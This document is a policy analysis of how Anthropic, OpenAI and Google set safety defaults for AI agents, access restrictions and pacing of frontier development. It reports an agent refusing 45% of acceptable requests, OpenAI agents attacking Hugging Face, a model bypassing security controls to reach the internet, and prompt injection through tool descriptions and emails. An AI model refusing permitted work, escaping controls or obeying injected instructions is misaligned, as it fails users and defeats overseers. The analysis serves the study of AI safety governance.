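When Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, it left most of the protection to developers. *Computer use*, a slightly later version of Anthropic's guidance, advises them to have a person confirm any decision with meaningful real-world consequences. Anthropic also steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and interacting with government websites. The AI Agent Index nevertheless listed the product's controls against harmful actions as "Unknown".

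OpenAI built confirmations into Operator. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test of the agent without safeguards on 100 typical tasks, such as shopping and managing email. The agent made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. The user could have reversed eight within minutes, but the other five were more serious and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

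OpenAI then trained Operator to ask before any action with outside effects. On 607 test tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have, and OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If that reduction applied evenly, the five serious mistakes in 100 tasks would fall to about one in 200 tasks. But the estimate seems to assume that users catch the mistake whenever Operator asks. If they caught it only half the time, confirmations would prevent 46% of the serious mistakes, leaving almost three in every 100 tasks.

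Operator had other limits as well:

- It refused some high-stakes tasks outright, including bank transfers and trading shares.
- On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" paused the agent when the user stopped watching.
- It did not collect or photograph the passwords and card numbers that users typed in themselves, according to OpenAI.

This caution made Operator less useful. In one of OpenAI's tests, it refused 45% of acceptable requests, compared with 10% for the latest version of GPT-4o, the general model it was built on.

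Little of this looks like a response to Anthropic. Anthropic's list of activities to avoid was mainly about harm to the public just before an American election, while OpenAI's confirmations mostly protected the user's money, messages and privacy. Google also used confirmations before OpenAI did, since Project Mariner already asked before purchases when Google showed it in December 2024. Avoiding refunds alone gives any company whose agent spends customers' money a strong reason to have it ask first.

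Anthropic had recommended human confirmation before Google or OpenAI showed their agents, but its rivals made it a default for ordinary users. When Anthropic began testing its own browser agent with subscribers in August 2025, that agent also asked before purchases, so if the default spread between these companies, it spread to Anthropic from its competitors.

OpenAI has kept these controls through several changes of model. The later version of Operator, based on o3, retained the confirmations and watch mode, and OpenAI described a monitor that pauses the agent if the screen seems to contain a prompt injection. OpenAI designed ChatGPT agent to extend the same controls, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). In Codex, auto-review still does not replace the user's approval for operating another application.

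Google went beyond advising developers who build their own agents. In October 2025 it released a model for operating computers with a separate safety service that assesses every proposed action. Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* gives bypassing CAPTCHAs and controlling medical devices as examples of what the controls cover. Google's *Computer use* explains that the developer's program may receive a label with each action, marking the action as allowed, blocked or in need of the user's approval. The developer still has to write the code that shows the approval request to the user.

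Anthropic's current guidance has moved in the same direction. The company's *Computer use tool* describes classifiers that detect a likely prompt injection and make Claude check whether the instruction came from the user. Developers can ask Anthropic to turn this off, for instance when no person is available to answer. Anthropic also tells developers to get users' consent before enabling computer use in their products.

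Other companies adopted far fewer of these safety defaults. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Only five, including Opera's Neon browser, offered some form of live supervision like watch mode. Three large companies with a public commitment to safety had their agents ask the user before making a purchase, but Comet, a browser agent from the smaller company Perplexity, carried out tasks with no approval step once the user had started it. HubSpot's business agents required approval by default, but customers could set them to run in the background without it.

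### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), its open standard for connecting AI to other software, a month after it released computer use. Previously, developers had to write a separate connector for every pairing of an AI application and a tool, so ten applications and fifty tools could require 500 connectors. With a shared standard, each application and each tool needs to support it only once, which reduces the work to 60 implementations.

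A request through MCP goes through four steps:

1. The owner of a tool, such as a calendar, runs a small program called an MCP server, which lists what the tool can do.
2. An AI application connects to the server and passes the list to its model.
3. The model chooses an action and fills in the details, and the application sends the request.
4. The server carries it out and returns the result, which the model reads.

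Anthropic's largest competitors adopted MCP within six months. OpenAI announced support in March 2025, starting with its software kit for building agents. In April, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, promised that Gemini would support it. Microsoft added MCP to its tool for building business agents in March and announced in May that Windows would support it too. By the end of the year, 20 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined supported MCP. They also note that many companies promoted their own connectors more heavily than the open ones.

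This case has the clearest evidence that rivals responded to Anthropic, because they adopted its standard by name. A common standard would probably have emerged anyway, since companies were duplicating so much work that they all had a reason to want one. OpenAI or Google might have written it, and the details would have been different. Anthropic therefore determined which standard the industry adopted, and probably when.

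The protocol's safety provisions did not spread as well. Anthropic wrote in the specification that applications should get the user's consent before using a tool, and that there should "always be a human in the loop" who can refuse. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation that developers may ignore for a good reason. The protocol also cannot enforce these recommendations. A person would have to approve the tool call after the model chooses it and before the application sends the request, but the server receives only the request and has no way to check whether anyone approved it.

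Cursor showed how little the recommendation restrained developers. It added MCP support in early 2025. Its next release, described in Cursor's *Agent is ready and UI refresh*, allowed users in Yolo mode to let the agent run MCP tools automatically. That release came about three months after Anthropic published the standard.

The first version also had weak security because Anthropic had left authentication, the process by which a server checks who is connecting, out of the core specification. This mattered less while most servers ran on the user's own computer, but companies soon wanted to offer them over the internet. A revision in March 2025 added an optional scheme based on OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons. OpenAI and Microsoft announced their support for the standard that same month, while Anthropic was still fixing this basic gap.

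Authentication does not prevent prompt injection either. An authenticated server can still return an email that contains hidden instructions, and a malicious one can put them in its tool descriptions, which the model reads before it acts. Each new connection lets an agent do more but also gives attackers another way in. Stein's study of MCP tools found that a growing share of downloads were of tools that let agents change things.

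In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. OpenAI and the payments company Block helped found the new foundation, and Google and Microsoft were among its backers. Anthropic gave up sole control of a standard its competitors depended on, which probably made it easier for them to keep using it. Anthropic also can no longer tighten the standard's rules on human approval by itself.

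MCP spread because it was free and useful, and because every new server made it more valuable to every application. Anthropic's market position had little to do with it. When Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, the company had far fewer users than OpenAI, and Claude Code did not exist. Permission prompts don't become more useful as more companies adopt them, and an agent that asks for approval may lose customers to one that doesn't.

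### What companies disclose about their agents

A company can also lead by publishing its agent's safety test results, so that customers ask other companies for the same information. The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found little sign of this. It reported that developers generally gave ample information about what their agents could do but only limited information about safety.

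The second edition covers fewer agents in more depth and uses different criteria for choosing them, so it cannot show a precise trend. The gap remained, however. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items.

| Safety information | Number of agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Safety report on the agent itself | 4 |
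| No results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information on outside testing | 23 |
| Program for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| Known security incidents or concerns | 8 |

The four agents with their own safety reports were ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In a case study elsewhere in the paper, Staufer and colleagues count only two, ChatGPT agent and Google's model, so the definition seems loose. They argue that a report on the underlying model is not enough, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

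Claude Code was the only agent with public information on all eight items, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information on one. These figures measure what companies publish, and a company may run tests it doesn't disclose. The researchers asked every developer for corrections, but only four gave substantive comments.

Anthropic's good score does not mean that its rivals copied it. OpenAI published its report on Operator in January 2025, a month before the Claude Code preview. The report included tests of the agent's mistakes, refusals and confirmations. Companies had also published reports on their chatbots for years before they sold agents. The three companies with the fullest disclosure also have the most money for testing and the most attention from governments, and they had all made public safety commitments before these launches.

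Figures on prompt injection follow a similar pattern. OpenAI measured how often injections succeeded against Operator and published the result at launch, seven months before Anthropic released its first attack figures for a browser agent. Anthropic has since published more figures, including some that made its newer models look worse. Perplexity has published research on defending against injection but, according to Staufer and colleagues, no safety results for Comet, even though outside researchers found several prompt injection vulnerabilities in it during 2025. Readers cannot use the published rates to rank the companies, because each company uses its own attacks and counts success differently.

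Other companies may not copy a leading company's good practice. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, was the only one of the 30 agents that added a cryptographic signature to its web requests, which lets a website confirm which agent is visiting. Six others presented themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers, and 21 had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Signatures would benefit websites, but an agent that identifies itself is easier for them to block.

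Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also influence other companies' agents through their models, since almost every agent in the Index ran on one of them. A company that builds on Claude gets Claude's trained refusals, whether or not it cares about safety, but not Claude Code's prompts or sandbox, which belong to the product around the model. Many builders of business agents in turn pass responsibility for safeguards to their customers, offering them as optional modules for the customers to set up.

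### The verdicts

| Practice | Was Anthropic first? | Evidence that rivals responded | Likely without Anthropic? | Did it last? | Anthropic's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking before edits and commands | For edits, among these four agents; not for commands | Codex CLI resembled Claude Code overall | Yes | Not at OpenAI, which relaxed it in four months | Weak |
| Sandboxes for coding agents | No, Codex CLI was earlier | None | Yes | Yes | None shown; it may have run the other way |
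| A model that approves actions | Unclear | Similar features at Cursor and OpenAI | Probably, perhaps later | Too early to tell | Possible |
| Confirmations in browser agents | Only as advice to developers | None | Yes | Yes, at OpenAI | Little |
| MCP as a way to connect tools | Yes | Rivals adopted it by name | A different standard, probably later | Yes | Strong |
| Human approval of MCP tools | Yes, as a recommendation | Little | Partly | Cursor soon let users skip it | Weak |
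| Safety reports on agents | No, OpenAI's report on Operator was earlier | None | Yes, at the largest companies | Yes, at the largest companies | Weak |

The weak verdicts count only against the claim that selling a leading agent causes competitors to adopt the same protections. They do not mean that Anthropic's defaults were bad. Claude Code kept asking for approval for longer than Codex did, and a buyer comparing the published safety information at the end of 2025 would have found the most about Claude Code. To support the claim about competitors, Anthropic would need an example of a default that lost it customers or slowed its users down, and that a rival then adopted and kept.

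## Who gets access and when: staged release, withholding and delay

A company immediately loses revenue when it turns customers away or holds back a finished model, so decisions about access are a good place to look for safety leadership that costs money. Anthropic has made four kinds of access decision, and people often conflate them when they argue about whether the company "held back".

| Decision | What it costs the developer | What it can protect |
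|---|---|---|
| Staging a release: a small group gets the product first | Early revenue, and perhaps the chance to reach the public before a rival | Later users, from faults the first group finds |
| Restricting use: some customers never get it, or have to prove who they are | Those customers' business and the cost of checking | Possible victims of the people who fail the check |
| Withholding a model: the company has it but does not sell it | Income from a model it has already paid for, and part of its lead | Outsiders, while they prepare for what the model can do |
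| Delaying training: the company starts its next model later | A later product, and possibly later successors too | Everyone, from dangers that begin before release, such as theft of the model |

Staged release, restricted access and withholding all apply to a model that already exists. The developer's own researchers can still use it to build the next one, so these decisions need not slow the arrival of more powerful AI. To slow it, a company has to delay training or limit how its own staff use a new model.

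### Developers first, then small pilots

When Anthropic opened computer use to developers in October 2024, it didn't check anyone's identity, so the main barrier was programming skill. That kept out people who might have run an unreliable agent in a browser logged in to their bank, but it did little to stop a criminal who could write a short program.

Anthropic was more careful with Claude for Chrome ten months later, because that agent worked in the user's own browser. The pilot began in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan and grew to 10,000 in September. Anthropic opened it to all Max subscribers in November, when it published the lower attack rates for Claude Opus 4.5. The company could therefore tie each expansion to evidence about prompt injection, which it had not done for computer use.

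A larger pilot is more likely to reveal rare faults. If a fault affects one user in 5,000 each month, a pilot of 1,000 people has an 18% chance of revealing it in a given month, and a pilot of 10,000 has an 86% chance. Staged release is less useful against deliberate attackers, who may well hold back an effective attack until the agent has millions of users.

Because of the pilots, Anthropic lost some of the consumer market to OpenAI, which was already selling ChatGPT agent to Plus subscribers at $20 a month. But Anthropic earned most of its money from businesses and programmers, so it could release a browser agent late without much harm to its business. Claude Code mattered far more to its revenue, and Anthropic released it to the general public three months after the preview.

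### Customers controlled from China

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from countries where it does not offer Claude, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by using a subsidiary in Singapore. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

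OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, more than a year before Anthropic introduced its own rule against Chinese users. Anthropic went further by considering who owned a customer as well as where it was located. The rule might keep Claude out of some military and intelligence work and make it harder for rivals to train their models on Claude's answers. But it cannot stop Chinese developers from building strong models, which limited what Anthropic's most expensive act of restraint achieved.

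### Mythos

Anthropic had the first of its Mythos models by February 2026. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. In April Anthropic announced that it would not sell the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave a preview to organisations that defend important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026), about 150 organisations received the preview.

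Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the general release on 9 June, in which the company sold one new model under two names. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but when a user asked about certain dangerous topics, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic admitted that harmless requests would sometimes trigger it. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

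Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by switching the models off for all customers. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration and was unimpressed, because the technique had found only a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

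Both models were back by 1 July. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases. The episode shows a weakness in selling a dangerous model behind filters. Anthropic and its outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, but somebody found a gap within days. This doesn't establish that the gap mattered, and Anthropic was not a neutral judge of that.

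Anthropic has kept the two levels of access. When it launched version 5.2 on 9 November, it again offered Fable to all users and let organisations working on security or biomedical research apply for Mythos through what it calls verification programs, which check identity and purpose (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). So the withholding of spring 2026 has become a lasting restriction, and the public has never had general access to Mythos, the version without the extra safeguards.

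The dates are consistent with Amodei's claim that the delay used up much of a lead of several months, since Anthropic had a model it could have sold between three and four months before the public could buy Fable. But outsiders cannot check how far ahead Anthropic was in February, or how much of the wait it needed anyway to build the safeguards and find enough computing power to serve the model. Anthropic could also still use Mythos for its own work during those months, so it lost less than a company that left its model unused would have.

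The defenders' head start was temporary too. Anthropic has since said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matches Mythos at cyber exploits. Glasswing's value therefore depends on how many serious flaws its members fixed before attackers could use a model of that strength. A few months is long enough to fix a browser and send everyone the update, but hospitals and water companies often take much longer to replace old software.

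### Restricted cyber access at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also restricts its models' cyber abilities. In February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security professionals fuller use of its models once they verify their identity. In April, a week after Anthropic announced the Mythos preview, OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its current model that refuses fewer security requests.

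Priority, one of the four tests of influence set out for safety defaults, counts against Anthropic on identity checks because OpenAI's program came two months before Glasswing. That program may even have influenced Anthropic's own verification programs. OpenAI's April launch looks more like a response to Anthropic, given the timing, but OpenAI was already expanding its program. Both companies also had strong reasons of their own to check who was using such models, including possible liability and government pressure.

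The two April launches also differed in how much potential revenue each company gave up. OpenAI gave defenders a more permissive version of a model that the public could already buy, whereas Anthropic kept its strongest model from nearly everyone. OpenAI therefore matched Anthropic in offering defenders special access, which brings in customers, but not in withholding a model from the public. Google joined Glasswing as a partner and so became a user of Anthropic's restricted model, but that is little evidence of how it would handle such a model of its own.

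### The February 2026 revision of the RSP

In February 2026, the same month that it had Mythos, Anthropic weakened its written promise to hold models back. Under the original Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, regardless of what rivals were doing. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now expects to delay only if it believes that it has a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe is serious.

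Anthropic argued that stopping alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moved and the careful ones would lose their place in research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped training while competitors continued. The company had also found that some of the highest safeguards in its old policy, such as protecting a model against theft by a determined government, might be impossible for one company. In exchange for the looser rule, it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

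These are serious reasons. A company that expects to break a promise under pressure should say so beforehand. But Anthropic had presented the RSP as an example for others, and the old promise was valuable because it bound the company even when keeping it would hurt. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME that he understood the change but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows without any single moment setting off an alarm.

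The new condition also lets Anthropic decide for itself whether a lead is significant, and the company has a commercial interest in deciding that it is not. If two equally advanced labs adopted the rule, neither would have to delay, however dangerous their models were.

Within weeks of relaxing its RSP, Anthropic withheld Mythos at real cost, and wrote in the model's system card that the RSP had not required this. The decision is reassuring about the company's intentions in the spring of 2026, but rivals and governments cannot base their plans on a choice that the company was free not to make.

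### Amodei's two essays on pacing

In September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). The first was that AI had advanced much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AI above a given level of capability gets built in a country or worldwide.

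He thought slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so researchers would have had little to study. He thinks they can learn a lot from today's models. If a slowdown gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities, he believed they could greatly reduce the danger.

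Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would admit outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators matter for the other two steps because a company will not slow down on the strength of a rival's promise that it cannot check.

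Amodei (2026) published the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. He conceded the central point of the company's critics, writing that the race to the top works better for a leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He added in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. This position is milder than Anthropic's earlier remark that safety is impossible from second place, and it weakens the case for accepting the acceleration.

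Anthropic announced three measures of restraint with the essay:

- It put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on making AI more capable.

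The pause on releases and the 14-day wait apply at different points in a model's life. The pause is another case of withholding, and it costs Anthropic sales. The wait applies inside the company and does not affect customers. It targets the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next, which none of Anthropic's earlier access restrictions addressed.

Anthropic delayed the training mainly to gain time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which reposted a TechCrunch report, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security. Smaller-scale research on new models continues, and Amodei expects it to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. He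 said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)).

Some readers doubted that the pause was a sacrifice. Under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would now spend its computing power on the later stages, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would invite a whistleblower. Transferring 100 people is harder to explain as ordinary scheduling. The evaluators now inside the company could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish what it had planned for November.

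ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A share price can rise for many reasons, but investors showed no sign of alarm at the company's caution.

### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the delay's length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

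It disappears because Anthropic's research continues while the one training run is postponed. During the delay, its staff and existing models keep finding better methods, which the January run can use. The resulting model may therefore be better than the one Anthropic would have started training in November.

Waiting periods do more, as long as companies apply them to every new model during the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026) made their own estimates for superintelligence (ASI) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, but they used the AI Futures Project's model of that period, so the two sets of results are not independent.

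| Wait before a new model may help with AI research | AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days, Amodei's proposal for a law | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

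A 14-day wait can achieve more than a single six-week delay because it is repeated for each generation of models. But Gould and Bostock point out that researchers keep using the previous model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he asked for in September. All these figures are medians or single results from an uncertain forecasting model, and someone who expects AI to speed up research less would get different ones.

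Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was scathing. He had earlier compared the September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changed the 50 to 85. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude remained, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to at most 84 days.

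The estimate of 2 to 3 days covers only how much later dangerous AI arrives, not what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If its engineers fix a security flaw that could have let a foreign government steal the new model, the delay will have been very valuable even if dangerous AI arrives no later. But better security at one company would do little to give the rest of the world more time, which was the September essay's argument for delay.

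### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining

OpenAI answered the September essay with an idea of its own. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published eight days before Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss. This is a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of *N* tokens it is

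*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ),

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *p*ₙ belongs to the last token. This quantity is also called log-perplexity. A perfect predictor would score 0, so lower is better.

Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He suggested developers promise not to cross an agreed limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit.

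The proposal came with data on 13 OpenAI models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, calculates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI would have taken about 11 months to cross a log-perplexity window of 0.02 at the old rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one, only slightly longer than Anthropic's training delay.

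A numerical limit has one clear advantage over Anthropic's measures, because a third party could check it and every company could face the same rule. It has several problems too:

- Companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, noted that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which makes each one easier to predict and its models look closer to any limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would largely deal with this.
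- A company could make its score worse on purpose. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), the extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable.
- The limit covers only the first stage of training. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models, with enough further training, could already become superhuman AI researchers.
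- Researchers would go on finding better methods that they could not yet use. Those methods could leak, or produce a sudden jump when somebody lifted the limit, which is the capability overhang again.

Larsen and colleagues still thought the proposal would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party enforced it, but OpenAI has not named one.

This is among the better evidence for a race to the top by the tests of influence. Anthropic called for pacing first, Pachocki linked to Amodei's essay when he wrote about shared safety measures, and he accepted a disadvantage by showing competitors where OpenAI stood. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, asking for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But OpenAI had its own reasons to worry after the Hugging Face incident.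 Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them bypassed security controls and reached the internet. OpenAI has also so far proposed a common limit but not adopted one alone, so nobody knows whether it would keep to a limit that hurt it.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune in September that the companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that he wanted pacing others could predict and verify instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Three months later, Anthropic's training delay was still ad hoc.

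### Spending a short lead

Anthropic's supporters say that a lead is worth having because a careful company can use the time for safety. But the lead may be short. Amodei justified calling six weeks "very substantial" by saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, the rival does not slow down, and Anthropic recovers none of the lost time. One six-week delay would use up almost half the lead, and a second would use up nearly all the rest. Amodei mentioned one year as the lower end of what would help, and Anthropic would need almost nine such delays to gain that much time. If its lead is less than a month, as some critics believe, the first delay would put it behind.

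Faster progress makes the problem worse. ABC News cited METR's recent estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a rival speeds up by the same factor, it will need only two months to close a gap that once took four.

A short lead can still give a lab enough time for work that has a definite end. Anthropic used the Mythos delay to build filters and give defenders time to patch software, and in June it needed only 19 days to get Fable back online with a new filter. Securing a model's weights is a good use of a few weeks, particularly before training starts, because a lab cannot recover a model once a thief has copied it. Researchers cannot schedule a solution to alignment this way. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will require many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China,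 and that this will therefore require an international agreement.

A company can also regain a lead it has given up. Lotz still placed Anthropic at the forefront in late November, five months after Fable's public release. That supports Amodei's view that the company has room to make sacrifices, but Anthropic had to keep racing to recover its position. This continued racing is the main complaint about the strategy in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top, drawing its rivals into both races, and he considers the safety standards at that "top" badly inadequate.

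If all the leading companies delay by the same amount, they all gain time and the leader keeps its lead, so even a company with a one-month lead could delay for a year without losing it. Anthropic's position then matters mostly for how much it helps the company bring the others to an agreement. A short lead may even help, since a rival that is close behind gives up less by agreeing to stay there. But without an agreement, the RSP's new condition means that the closer rivals get, the less Anthropic has promised to delay.
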